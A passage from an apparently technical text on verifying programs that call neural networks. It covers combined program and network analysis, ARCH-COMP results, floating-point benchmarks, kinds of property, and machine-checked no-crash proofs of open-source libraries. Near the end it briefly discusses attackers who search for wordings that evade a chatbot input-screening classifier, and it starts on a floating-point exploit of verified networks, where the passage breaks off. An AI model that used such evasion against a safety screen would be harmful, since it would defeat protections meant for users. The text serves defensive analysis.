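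## Programs that call neural networks

Most neural networks run inside ordinary programs. The program prepares the network's inputs, calls it and acts on the result, so a proof about the whole system has to cover both parts. If an engineer checks the code with a software verifier and the network with a network verifier, both checks can fail even when the program is safe.

### Why separate checks are not enough

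In this function, `net` is the network version of the running example, which computes the distance between x and y. Both arguments again lie between 0 and 1000.

```python
def travel_time(x, y):
    x = max(x, 100)
    y = max(y, 100)
    d = net(x, y)
    return 5000 / (1000 - d)
```

The last line divides by zero if d is 1000. Suppose the engineer requires the network's output to stay at or below 900 to leave a margin. The network violates this limit on its full input range, because `net(1000, 0)` is 1000. A verifier that analyzes only the code has to assume that `net` could return any number, including 1000, so it also raises an alarm.

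Yet the program never crashes. Its first two lines raise any smaller input to 100, so the network receives only values from 100 to 1000, and two such values are at most 900 apart. A combined analysis can prove this in three steps:

1. The code analysis finds that x and y are between 100 and 1000 when the program calls the network.
2. The network analysis encloses the output for those inputs. A zonotope gives exactly 0 to 900.
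3. The code analysis continues with d between 0 and 900. The divisor is then between 100 and 1000, so it is never zero.

With intervals in the second step, the enclosure would be 0 to 1800, and the false alarm would return.

Here an engineer could read the limits from the code and give them to a network verifier by hand. That is much harder when a network's output affects the inputs the network later receives. In a self-driving car, for example, the network takes the speed as an input and its output changes the speed, so the possible inputs and outputs depend on each other.

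### Passing sets between two analysers

Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Safety Verification of Programs Invoking Neural Networks*, built what they describe as the first analysis in which a program analyser and a network analyser exchange results in both directions. The program analyser, Crab, is an abstract interpreter for compiled C code. When it reaches a call to the network, it does the following:

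1. It takes the set of possible program states and keeps only the variables that the network receives.
2. It converts this set into a form that the network analyser can use.
3. The network analyser, either DeepSymbol or ERAN, encloses the possible outputs.
4. Crab converts the enclosure back and uses it as the new range of the output variable.

If the call is inside a loop, Crab repeats these steps until its sets stop changing. The conversions may enlarge a set but never remove a possible value, so the result is sound.

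A conversion can still enlarge a set too much. Suppose the network picks one of eight moves, numbered 0 to 7, and the analysis shows that only moves 1 and 7 are possible. An interval containing both would also include moves 2 to 6, and one of those might cause a crash. Christakis and colleagues therefore had Crab store unions of boxes.

They also added a precise way to read arrays, because the program stores its map in one. Their example is an array containing 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13. If the index is between 0 and 6, looking up each entry in that range shows that the result is at most 8. An analysis that keeps a single range for the whole array would allow results up to 13.

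### Results on Racetrack

Christakis and colleagues tested the method on 26 variants of Racetrack, a standard problem in which a vehicle on a grid must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. The controller is about 400 lines of C. It runs for up to 50 steps and at each step calls a small network with 14 inputs and nine outputs to choose the acceleration. The variants differ in the map, the amount of training, the random disturbances and the surrounding code.

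Under one disturbance, the controller can apply no acceleration instead of the network's choice, except near obstacles. With two possibilities at each step, a single starting position can lead to up to 2^50 runs. Under another disturbance, the controller can apply any acceleration to which the network might give a confidence above 0.25. The table shows the number of starting cells from which the analysis proved that a vehicle with a well-trained network always reaches the goal.

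| Map | Skipped acceleration, DeepSymbol | Skipped acceleration, ERAN | Uncertain choice, DeepSymbol | Uncertain choice, ERAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 216 | 214 | 170 | 181 |
| Large | 455 | 459 | 109 | 131 |
| Ring | 499 | 485 | 195 | 203 |

With skipped accelerations, these were the vast majority of starting cells. When Crab had to allow for any network output, it could not rule out a crash from any cell on any map.

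The surrounding code can also make up for a network's mistakes. In one variant, the controller simulates the next few moves and reverses the acceleration if it predicts a crash. With a moderately trained network, the analysis proved some cells safe that it could not prove safe without this safeguard. But the average time per cell rose from 28 to 107 minutes when the controller simulated three moves.

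Racetrack is much simpler than real driving, and its controller uses only whole numbers. Christakis and colleagues ran a separate analysis for each starting cell, which took 8 to 19 minutes on average for the cases in the table. A cell without a proof may still be safe, because the predicted crash may be a false alarm.

Later work has approached the same problem through programming languages. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers have concentrated on efficient algorithms and treated language support as secondary. Vehicle, a language for this purpose (cited in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, 2025), lets an engineer state a property in the program's own units, such as metres, even if the network takes rescaled numbers. Vehicle translates the property into queries for a network verifier. If the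 verifier proves the property, the engineer can assume it in a proof about the rest of the program. The property works like a function's contract, so the engineer has to find a suitable one, whereas Crab works out the sets automatically.

### Why enclosures grow over repeated calls

When a program calls a network repeatedly, the enclosure after each step becomes the input set for the next, so any overestimation carries over and the next step can add to it.

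Suppose x is a car's distance from the centre of its lane in centimetres, starting anywhere from −100 to 100. A network computes a steering correction, and the program applies it ten times:

```python
for step in range(10):
    x = x - net(x)
```

This network has two neurons and computes ReLU(x)/2 − ReLU(−x)/2, which always equals x/2. Each step therefore halves the distance, and after ten steps the car is within 0.1 cm of the centre.

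On the first step, interval arithmetic gives exact bounds of −50 and 50 for the correction. But it then gives bounds of −150 and 150 for x − net(x), because it doesn't track that the correction is always half of x. The interval becomes 1.5 times as wide at every step, although the real range halves.

A zonotope propagated through both the network and the subtraction keeps most of this relationship. It overestimates the reachable values only because of the two undecided ReLUs, and its range shrinks by a quarter at each step.

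| Steps | Real range (cm) | Zonotope | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±100 | ±100 | ±100 |
| 1 | ±50 | ±75 | ±150 |
| 2 | ±25 | ±56 | ±225 |
| 5 | ±3.1 | ±24 | ±759 |
| 10 | ±0.1 | ±5.6 | ±5,767 |

If the car had to stay within 200 cm of the centre, intervals would raise a false alarm at the second step. The zonotope would prove the property for all ten steps, but by the tenth step it is about 58 times too wide.

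Splitting the starting range at 0 removes the rest of the excess. If x is between 0 and 100, both neurons are decided, so the zonotope gives exactly 0 to 50, then 0 to 25, and so on. The other half works the same way, so two cases give the exact range at every step.

Splitting the starting range helps less with intervals, because the enclosure of each piece still becomes 1.5 times as wide at every step. If the verifier cuts the range into 100 pieces of 2 cm, the enclosure of each piece is 115 cm wide after ten steps and about 6,650 cm after twenty.

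Zhang and Xu avoid the growth by storing pairs of states, each containing a starting state and the state it leads to after t steps. In the lane example, the pairs after ten steps are (x, x/1024), so the set still records exactly how the two states are related. A verifier can also work backwards by keeping only the pairs whose second state is unsafe. The first states in those pairs are the starting states that lead to unsafe ones. Zhang and Xu apply this to systems in which recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, model both the controller and the machine it controls.

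### ARCH-COMP 2026

Researchers compare tools for this kind of problem at ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition that does not rank the tools. In the category for neural controllers, a network reads the state of a physical system at regular intervals and outputs a control signal. Differential equations describe how the system moves between these readings, so the tools must enclose that motion as well as the network's output.

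Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, present results for four tools and 12 benchmarks. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes. CROWN-Reach combines the linear bounds of α,β-CROWN with Taylor models, which are polynomials with an added error interval. JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the physical system. The results for these three tools were:

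| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car following, cart stabilisation, unicycle, single pendulum, attitude control | all proved | all proved | all proved |
| Vertical collision avoidance | 3 proved, 5 refuted | 3 proved, 5 refuted | 2 proved, 2 refuted |
| Double pendulum, first controller | unknown | proved | proved |
| Double pendulum, second controller | refuted | refuted | refuted |
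| Airplane | refuted | refuted | refuted |
| Robot navigation, standard training | proved | proved | unknown |
| Robot navigation, robust training | proved | proved | proved |
| Quadrotor | proved | proved | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | no result | unknown |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | proved for a smaller starting set | unknown | no result |

The fourth tool, immrax, reported only six results, and it analyzed a changed system in which the network updates its output continuously instead of at intervals. It found a violation in this version of the single pendulum, although the other tools proved the original version safe.

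The collision-avoidance results are also for a simplified problem. The full property lets the pilot choose any of several accelerations at each step, but the tools checked only pilots who always choose the middle acceleration or always choose the worst one. A proof for these two cases does not cover a pilot who mixes the choices.

On the quadrotor, the two ways to reduce overestimation took very different amounts of time. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 boxes and took almost 58 minutes, while CORA used tighter sets and took 33 seconds on the same hardware. JuliaReach could prove the property only after shrinking each of the six starting ranges to a hundredth of its size.

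The way a neural network is trained can also make it easier to verify. In a robot navigation benchmark, CORA needed 412 seconds and repeated splitting to verify a controller trained on individual points, but only 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of inputs.

The pole-balancing controller acts every 0.02 seconds, and the property covers 10 seconds, so the tools must enclose 500 calls to the network. The car-following benchmark needs only 50. CORA succeeded on the pole-balancing benchmark after reducing each of the four starting ranges to 40% of its width, which leaves less than 3% of the original set.

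No tool has solved spacecraft docking, in which the speed limit depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear limit. Growing enclosures of the reachable states probably contribute too. CORA's enclosure expands rapidly over time even though simulations look stable, and JuliaReach proved that the spacecraft obeys the same limit once the range of starting speeds was halved.

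The networks in these benchmarks have at most about a thousand neurons, and the longest property covers 40 seconds. The benchmarks were the same as in 2025, and the verdicts hardly changed, though JuliaReach became several times faster on some problems.

### Writing the network out as ordinary code

A third approach is to translate the network into C and give the whole program to a software verifier. The verifier then doesn't have to convert between two kinds of set, and it can check the calculations the computer will actually perform.

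A neural network's floating-point calculations can differ from its mathematical definition. Mathematically, the activation function x/(|x| + 1), called SoftSign, never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, its value falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 when x is about 0.000003 larger. A verifier that uses real numbers would miss this decrease.

*NeuroCodeBench* (Manino, Menezes and colleagues, 2023) presented a first set of such problems, with 32 networks and 607 properties. The current version, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, has 912 problems, ranging from single mathematical functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) used this version to test eight verifiers from SV-COMP 2024, with a limit of 15 minutes of processor time per problem.

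| Verifier | Correct | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAchecker | 37 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 903 |

The number of correct verdicts is a poor measure by itself, because a program that always printed "unsafe" would get 462 right, more than any verifier did. Most of the verifiers' wrong verdicts were false alarms, but all ten of PeSCo's were "safe" verdicts on programs that had counterexamples.

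The verifiers did best on single layers with at most ten values, where they solved 42% of the problems on average. They averaged below 10% on each group of complete networks. ESBMC, whose developers also wrote the benchmark, solved 6 of 96 problems about networks that approximate a polynomial.

Two groups of problems came from VNN-COMP, so they allow a rough comparison with dedicated neural network verifiers. Those verifiers had already solved all 331 of these problems for the real-number versions of the networks. CBMC solved 80 of them, and the other seven software verifiers solved none.

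The software verifiers do worse partly because their problem is harder, since they must account for the rounding in every operation. An SMT solver may need a circuit of thousands of logic gates to represent a single 32-bit multiplication. For some networks with more than 6,000 parameters, Manino and colleagues suspect that ESBMC ran out of time before it finished building the formula.

General software verifiers also lack the linear bounds and branch-and-bound search that make network verifiers fast. Manino and colleagues plan to adapt both methods to floating-point code.

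Library functions cause further errors. When a network calls a function such as the exponential, the verifier may not have the code that computes it. Manino and colleagues tried supplying C code for these functions from two libraries. One library removed almost all of the wrong verdicts from CBMC and Pinaka, with little effect on the number of correct ones. With the same library, CPAchecker and PeSCo gave more verdicts, but most were wrong.

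The two kinds of arithmetic usually gave the same verdict on problems with known real-number counterexamples. The VNN-COMP problems originally included 208 of these, and 206 had at least one counterexample that also made the C program fail. Manino and colleagues could not check the "safe" verdicts in the same way, because that would require a proof about the C code.

The benchmark has also exposed faults in the verifiers. When Manino and colleagues ran older versions of ESBMC on it, the worst gave 295 wrong verdicts because of an error in its implementation of k-induction. ESBMC's developers discovered the error only after they released the first NeuroCodeBench. The 2025 version of ESBMC solved 231 problems but gave ten wrong verdicts, while the 2026 version gave none but solved only 114.

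## Which properties each method can establish

A property can be that something never happens or that it sometimes happens. "The output never exceeds 1200" applies to every permitted input, so one input whose output is above 1200 refutes it. "The output sometimes exceeds 900" can be proved with a single input, but refuting it requires an argument about every permitted input.

An enclosure can prove that a behavior never occurs, but it usually can't confirm that the behavior sometimes does. Testing can confirm that it does, but can rule it out only by trying every input. An SMT solver can establish either, given enough time, if its theory is decidable. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) describes the difference between "never" and "sometimes" as one between "forall" and "exists" claims. It adds that people can easily check a bug report, whereas a proof depends on definitions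 and models that are much harder to check.

### Output limits on a bounded input set

The earlier sections most often used the property that, for every x in a bounded set X, f(x) is outside a fixed set U.

The limit can also depend on the input. For example, the distance between x and y should never exceed x + y when both are at least 0. A tool that accepts only fixed limits can still check this if the engineer adds a layer to the network that computes

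> ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x) − x − y

and declares any result above 0 unsafe. The zonotope from the running example puts this between −2000 and 1000, which is a false alarm. Splitting on the first neuron settles the question. The formula becomes −2y if x is at least y and −2x otherwise, and neither is ever positive.

Competition benchmarks use the same technique. In one that Kaulen and colleagues describe, a network steers a taxiing aircraft, and its output must stay within a margin of a linear formula in the inputs. The competition's file format couldn't express that, so the designers added a connection that carries the inputs through to the output. The limits in a power-grid benchmark involve sines and cosines, which the format doesn't support either, so the designers made the network itself calculate how far each limit is exceeded.

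### Local robustness

A classifier is locally robust at an input x₀ if it gives every input within distance ε of x₀ the same label as x₀. If that label is c, the unsafe set contains every output in which some other label scores at least as high as c.

Suppose a program labels two points "near" if the running example's output is below 500 and "far" otherwise. For x = 300 and y = 700 the output is 400, so the label is "near". If each input can change by up to 40, interval arithmetic bounds the output between 320 and 480, which proves the label can't change. If each can change by up to 60, the inputs 240 and 760 give 520, so the label is no longer robust. The label is robust only if each input changes by less than 50, because changing both by 50 can raise the output to exactly 500, which is labelled "far".

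A robustness proof shows that a network gives the same label to every input close to a given one, whether or not that label is right. If the network labels a photograph of a stop sign as a speed limit, the proof shows that it gives the same wrong label to every similar photograph. Each proof covers only the neighbourhood of one input, so even a high verified accuracy on test images doesn't guarantee the same accuracy on other images.

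Distance can be measured by something other than changes to individual pixels. In one benchmark that Kaulen and colleagues describe, a second network slants pictures of handwritten digits, controlled by a few numbers. The benchmark joins this network to the classifier and uses a ball around typical values of those numbers as the input set. A proof then covers every picture that the second network can produce from the original with those settings, but real handwriting may slant in ways that the network can't produce.

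### Safety over unlimited time

A program may have to stay safe however long it runs. Let I be the set of states in which it can start and U the set of unsafe states. Staying safe means that no run starting in I ever enters U.

The usual proof uses an inductive invariant, which generalises the loop invariant that Nagini needed for `climb`. An inductive invariant is a set J of states that contains every starting state, no unsafe state, and every state that can follow a state in J.

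The lane-keeping loop from the previous section shows how much work an invariant can save. The car starts within 100 cm of the centre of its lane and must stay within 200 cm. Let J be the set of positions from −100 to 100. A zonotope starting from J gives positions from −75 to 75 after one step. These all lie in J, so this single enclosure proves the car safe forever. The proof would still hold if wind could push the car up to 20 cm at every step, because the range would be −95 to 95. Intervals give a range of −150 to 150 after one step, which extends outside J, so they give no proof.

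Engineers often use a Lyapunov function V to find invariants for controllers. V assigns each state a number that falls at every step. For the car, V can be the distance from the centre. The states in which V is below some limit c form an invariant, because V can't rise back to c. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark of this kind for a small drone. A ReLU network approximates the drone's motion, so a proof applies to the real drone only as far as the network matches that motion.

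Loops that can run any number of times, like the one in `climb` when its inputs have no limits, are what make an invariant necessary. An infinite input range alone doesn't require one: `gap` has no loop, and interval arithmetic with infinite limits shows that its output is at least 0 for any two integers.

In *Leveraging LLMs for Program Verification*, Kamath, Senthilnathan and colleagues point out that finding an inductive invariant is undecidable in general. They use a language model to suggest invariants and a checker to test them, as ESBMC can.

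Safety properties are easier to refute, because every violation happens after a finite number of steps. A test or a bounded model checker can find the violation if it runs the program for long enough.

### Termination and other things that must eventually happen

Some properties require every run of a program to eventually reach a goal state, such as having returned a result or answered a request. No finite run can refute such a property, because the program might still reach the goal at the next step.

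This version of `climb` has a plausible mistake:

```python
def climb_to(x, y):
    n = 0
    while x != y:
        x += 1
        n += 1
    return n
```

The function works if x is at most y. If x starts above y, the loop never ends, because x moves further from y in every round. A test with a ten-second limit would show only that the function takes more than ten seconds. Checking for a repeated state would catch the Zune's frozen loop, but it doesn't help here because x has a new value in every round.

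An inductive invariant can prove that a program never finishes, by the same kind of argument that proved the car safe. Let J be the set of states in which x is greater than y. The loop continues from every state in J, and adding 1 to x keeps it greater than y, so a run that enters J stays there and never finishes. An SMT solver can check both facts at once.

A proof that a loop ends uses a quantity that decreases with each iteration, such as y − x in the original `climb`. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the programmer writes this quantity in a "decreases" clause. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) describes such annotations as a barrier to wider use, because most developers have never studied the logic behind them. It proposes using a language model to add them.

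If a program has finitely many states and takes no further input, every endless run repeats a state. A verifier can then save a copy of one state and check whether the program can return to it, which is an ordinary reachability question. Engineers can also set a deadline, such as "the function returns within 1,000 rounds." This is a safety property, so a single slow run refutes it.

### Properties that compare two runs

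Some requirements concern how two outputs relate, and either could be acceptable on its own. Such a requirement holds if no permitted pair of inputs, x and x′, leads to an unsafe pair of outputs.

| Property | Permitted pairs of inputs | Unsafe pairs of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | x is at most x′ | f(x) is greater than f(x′) |
| Fairness | alike except for a protected attribute, such as sex | different decisions |
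| Equivalence of programs f and h | x and x′ are the same | f(x) differs from h(x′) |
| No information leak | same public part, any secret parts | different public outputs |

To turn such a property into a reachability question, we can write a program that contains two copies of the original:

```python
def pair(x1, x2, y):
    return gap(x1, y), gap(x2, y)
```

Suppose the property is that the distance never falls as x rises. The input set contains every combination of x1, x2 and y in which x1 is at most x2, and an output is unsafe if the first distance is greater than the second. The property fails for x1 = 300, x2 = 400 and y = 800, which give distances of 500 and 400. It holds if x1 and x2 must both be at least y, because the distances are then x1 − y and x2 − y.

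For networks, the two copies use the same weights. Kaulen and colleagues describe benchmarks with monotonicity properties of this kind, including one for a network that estimates how many records a database query will return.

An SMT solver can handle the combined program exactly, but it has twice as many neurons to consider. Enclosures have a further problem. Suppose both copies of the running example receive the same x and y, so the difference between their outputs is always 0. A zonotope gives each copy its own error coefficients:

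> (500 + 250e₃ + 250e₄) − (500 + 250e₅ + 250e₆)

This ranges from −1000 to 1000, which is no tighter than intervals limited to each copy's true range. Specialised tools reduce the error by tracking the difference between matching neurons through both copies.

Property-based testing works well for refuting these properties if the test generates pairs that satisfy the input condition. Two independently generated random loan applicants would almost never differ only in sex, so the test should generate one applicant and change that attribute to create the second.

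The formula may still miss part of what people mean by the property. A lender could pass the fairness check and still discriminate by postcode. A check for information leaks can compare two copies of a login program that store different passwords, to see whether both give the same reply to a wrong password. This check would miss a leak through the time the program takes, unless the output includes the time.

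Some properties need more copies. Checking that a comparison function for sorting is transitive involves three runs, because if the function places a before b and b before c, it must also place a before c. Other properties, such as "for every run there is another with the same public output but a different secret", can't be reduced to reachability by adding copies. They combine "for every" with "there is", whereas a reachability question uses only one kind of quantifier.

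One advantage of checking equivalence is that the original program serves as the specification. Theorem's *lf-lean* uses this to check translations between Rocq and Lean, two languages for writing proofs. A tool generates a theorem that any correct translation of the source code must satisfy. AI models must then produce both the translation and its proof.

### Full functional correctness

A program is fully correct if it returns a result for every permitted input and the result meets a complete specification. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* suggests that, in practice, the specification should rule out anything the program's users would consider a bug. For `gap`, the specification is that the result equals |x − y|. For a sorting function, the result must be in order and must contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Without the second requirement,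 a function that always returned an empty list would count as correct.

A well-known example is CompCert, a compiler from C to machine code. Its specification requires the machine code to behave as the C program does, which is a form of equivalence. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists it among the first major successes in verifying large software. According to Dafny, the proofs take eight times as many lines as the compiler.

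Writing the specification can be the hardest part. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) studied logic bugs, in which software breaks the often unwritten rules for how it should work. These bugs rarely cause a crash, so ordinary tools miss them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports results for 21 known bugs in four open-source projects. The model, Claude Mythos 5, received either the code alone or the code and the rule it broke.

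| Method | Bugs found from code alone | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an AI agent | 11 | 20 |
| Correctness proofs in ordinary language | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 2 |
| Fuzzing (running many generated inputs) | 0 | 1 |

In the symbolic execution trial with the rule, the model found 13 bugs by reading the code, but the symbolic execution engine confirmed only two. Newer Claude models had also memorized most of the older bugs during training, so the totals may be too high. Memorization is a weaker explanation for the rise from 8 to 21, because both tests used the same model.

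A complete specification is rarely possible for a neural network, because people usually train networks for tasks that they can't define with a formula. One exception is a network that replaces a lookup table, as those in ACAS Xu do, because the table gives the correct output for every entry.

### Machine-checked proof

When an automatic tool can't find a proof, a person or an AI system can state the theorem and write a proof in the language of a proof assistant, such as Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the rules of logic.

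This theorem in Lean covers half of the specification of `gap`:

```lean
theorem gap_correct (x y : Int) (h : y ≤ x) :
    max (x - y) 0 + max (y - x) 0 = x - y := by
  omega
```

The first line introduces two integers and the assumption that y is at most x, and the next line is the claim. `omega` calls a procedure that finds proofs in linear integer arithmetic, and the kernel checks the proof. The integers have no upper limit, so no amount of testing could establish the claim. The theorem is about a formula, so someone still has to show that the Python code computes that formula.

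Proof assistants can express almost any mathematical statement, including inductive invariants, termination and full correctness, but the author has to supply the ideas that an automatic tool would fail to find. Until recently, doing this for a large program took experts years. Language models suit the task because it doesn't matter if they write nonsense, as Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction*. The kernel rejects an invalid proof and the model tries again. Lean's kernel also has versions in several programming languages, which allows cross-checking, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

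The kernel checks the proof, but not whether the theorem states the intended property. Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that someone must still write down how an application should behave before an AI system can verify it.

### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem avoided much of that work by using existing tests. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

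The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software. A fuzz test is a small program that passes a string of bytes to a library and reports a failure if the library crashes. Normally a computer runs it on many strings. Claude instead proved that for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). The number of possible inputs has over 150 million digits. Since the program has to exit, the property includes termination as well as safety.

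Claude proved this for 239 entry points, each the starting point of one fuzz test. The work took a few weeks. The proofs, which Rocq checked, total about 180 million lines, and a typical proof has about 600,000, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*. Claude repaired the bugs it found and then proved the theorem for the repaired code. One of the bugs, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory, which a fuzzer would be unlikely to try.

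The proofs concern machine code for RISC-V, a type of processor. Keles explains that a proof at this level doesn't rely on the compiler, and that one model of the processor covers programs from many languages. Most computers use other processors, though. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a similar kind of proof for a program on x86, which is much more common than RISC-V but harder to model.

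A library can satisfy the theorem and still give wrong answers. For example, an image decoder that turned every picture upside down would pass. The proofs also don't cover functions that the fuzz tests don't call, larger inputs, or programs that run several threads at once. They assume a simplified model of Linux and a fixed amount of memory. Claude couldn't prove some other entry points safe, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those too.

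### Properties about proportions of inputs

Some requirements allow at most a share δ of inputs to lead to an unsafe output. One counterexample doesn't refute such a requirement. The requirement also needs a distribution, which specifies how likely each input is.

For small input sets, a computer can count the failures. If outputs above 900 are unsafe, the Python version of `gap` fails on 10,100 of its 1,002,001 input pairs, or about 1.01%. For the network, the unsafe inputs form two triangles in corners of the input square and cover exactly 1% of its area.

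Branch and bound can bound the unsafe share without computing it exactly. Here it cuts the input square into 64 strips each way, giving 4,096 equal boxes, and uses intervals to enclose the outputs of each. In 30 boxes, every output is above 900. In another 26, the enclosure extends both above and below 900, and the rest are safe. The unsafe share is therefore between 0.73% (30/4096) and 1.37% (56/4096), and smaller boxes would narrow this range.

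SMT solvers usually stop at the first solution, so counting solutions exactly requires a different program, called a model counter. Counting can be much harder than finding one solution. If a formula has a billion solutions, a solver may find one easily, but a model counter has to account for all of them.

Random testing scales better and gives a statistical answer, such as the rule of three's limit on the failure rate. Conformal methods instead use random draws to find an output limit that most inputs respect:

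1. Draw n inputs independently from the chosen distribution and run the program on each.
2. Sort the outputs and take the kth smallest as the limit.
3. The output for a new input from the same distribution will be at or below this limit with a probability of at least k/(n + 1).

This is because the new output is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 outputs. If it is among the k lowest, it can't exceed the limit. In the running example, 999 uniform draws and k = 990 give a probability of 99%, and the limit is usually near 900.

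This works for a network of any size, because it only requires running the network. NNV's sampling mode for very large networks is a conformal method. The probability is an average over both the original draws and the new input, so an unlucky set of draws can produce a limit that is too low. Like the rule of three, the result applies only to the distribution of the draws, so it doesn't cover inputs chosen by an attacker. It also can't prove that a failure never happens. The same 999 draws on `gap_buggy` would almost certainly miss the bug, and the 99% guarantee would still be correct.

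### Properties that nobody can write as a formula

No one has a formula for "the answer is harmful" or "the picture shows a cat". Keles compares software to a car. The engine has a precise job, like a database, but there is no mathematical definition of a good seat or a good user interface.

Verifiers can only check a stand-in for such a property. The competition benchmark safeNLP is a good test of how much that achieves. It concerns two tasks, recognising when a user asks whether a chatbot is human and screening questions to medical chatbots. For the first task, Kaulen and colleagues describe the procedure as follows:

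1. Take a sentence that asks whether the chatbot is human.
2. Produce variations with the same meaning by changing characters and words and by having a language model rephrase it.
3. Convert each variation into a list of 30 numbers, called an embedding, with another language model.
4. Find the smallest box that contains all the embeddings.
5. Prove that a small classifier gives every point in the box the right label.

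The benchmark has 1,080 such boxes across the two tasks, and each verifier gets 20 seconds per box. The classifier has one hidden layer of 128 neurons, which is small enough for current tools to handle the proofs easily.

The boxes are hard to relate to sentences. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024), whose method produced the benchmark, calls this problem the embedding gap. A box with 30 dimensions has 2^30 corners, about a billion, and most are far from any of the sentences that defined it. Usually only a tiny fraction of the points in a verified box correspond to valid sentences, and nobody can list those sentences because the embedding can't be reversed.

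A box can also contain a sentence with the wrong meaning. Casadio and colleagues had a language model rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" One result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which omits the question of whether the chatbot is human. If that sentence's embedding lies in the box, the proof guarantees that the classifier will misclassify it.

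The proof does establish that the classifier will recognise any sentence whose embedding lies in the box. This adds nothing for a particular sentence, because one could run the classifier on it. For sentences in general, one could run the classifier on new paraphrases and measure its success rate directly, without a proof. Measuring how many of those paraphrases fall in the box would give only a lower bound on that rate. If 80% do, the classifier recognises at least 80% of them.

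The proof adds protection against an attacker who deliberately searches for a wording the classifier misses. The classifier will recognise any question whose embedding is in the box, however it is worded. The attacker has to find a wording whose embedding is outside the box, and the proof doesn't show how hard that is. Casadio and colleagues found that small regions around single sentences are easier to verify but contain fewer new sentences. Boxes built from paraphrases did better on both counts.

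Kaulen and colleagues suggest using a classifier to screen inputs before they reach a larger system. If that system is a chatbot, a proof about the classifier wouldn't cover the chatbot's answers, even if the classifier were perfect. People can judge a random sample of those answers, which gives a statistical limit on the share that are harmful by their standards.

### Properties and methods compared

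The table assumes that each tool models the program correctly and has enough time. In the SMT column, it also assumes a decidable theory.

| Property | Set propagation | SMT solving | Property-based testing | Machine-checked proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output limits, bounded inputs | proves if the enclosure is tight enough | proves or refutes | refutes; proves only by trying every input | proves or refutes |
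| Local robustness | same as above | proves or refutes | refutes | proves or refutes |
| Safety over unlimited time | proves if it finds an invariant | proves with an invariant or k-induction; refutes by finding a finite run | refutes | proves with an invariant |
| Termination | can help to show that a quantity keeps falling | checks a falling quantity, or a set of states the loop can't leave | neither, unless there is a deadline | proves or refutes |
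| Comparison of two runs | proves, but often too loosely without special methods | proves or refutes, with twice as many variables | refutes if it generates suitable pairs | proves or refutes |
| Full functional correctness | rarely precise enough | proves contracts if someone supplies the invariants | refutes, for example against a trusted implementation | proves, given a complete specification |
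| Proportion of unsafe inputs | upper and lower limits by splitting into boxes | needs a model counter | estimate with stated confidence, from independent draws | proves if the theorem includes the distribution |
| No formula, such as "harmful" | only a stand-in | only a stand-in | estimate, if people judge the outputs | only a stand-in |

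## What a verdict of safe depends on

A verdict of "safe" is a statement about a mathematical model of a program. To conclude that the deployed program is safe, an engineer also needs five premises:

1. The computer that runs the program does the same arithmetic as the model.
2. No bug in the verifier affected the verdict.
3. The model behaves as the programming language does.
4. The property rules out everything the engineer wanted to rule out.
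5. The inputs that arrive in use belong to the input set.

If all five are true, the program is safe. If any is false, the program may still be safe, but the verdict doesn't show that it is.

### The order of a sum can change its result

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which has room for a fixed number of digits, and they round after each operation. A 64-bit float can represent every whole number up to 2^53, but just above that it can represent only the even ones. This affects even a short sum in Python:

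```python
big = 2.0**53
big + 1 - big     # 0.0
big - big + 1     # 1.0
```

Both sums should be 1. In the first, Python can't represent `big + 1`, so it rounds back to `big`, and the 1 disappears.

Neural networks add up long lists of products. A graphics processor splits each list into parts and adds them in parallel, so the order of addition can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs in a batch. On some systems, the order changes from run to run.

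Rounding usually has a tiny effect. In the running example with fractional inputs, it changes the output by less than 10⁻¹², and the largest output is 200 below the limit. Rounding can reverse a verdict only if an output is very close to the limit or if someone has designed the network to magnify the errors.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed how an attacker could exploit close cases. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming, to check two image classifiers. Their attack had three steps:

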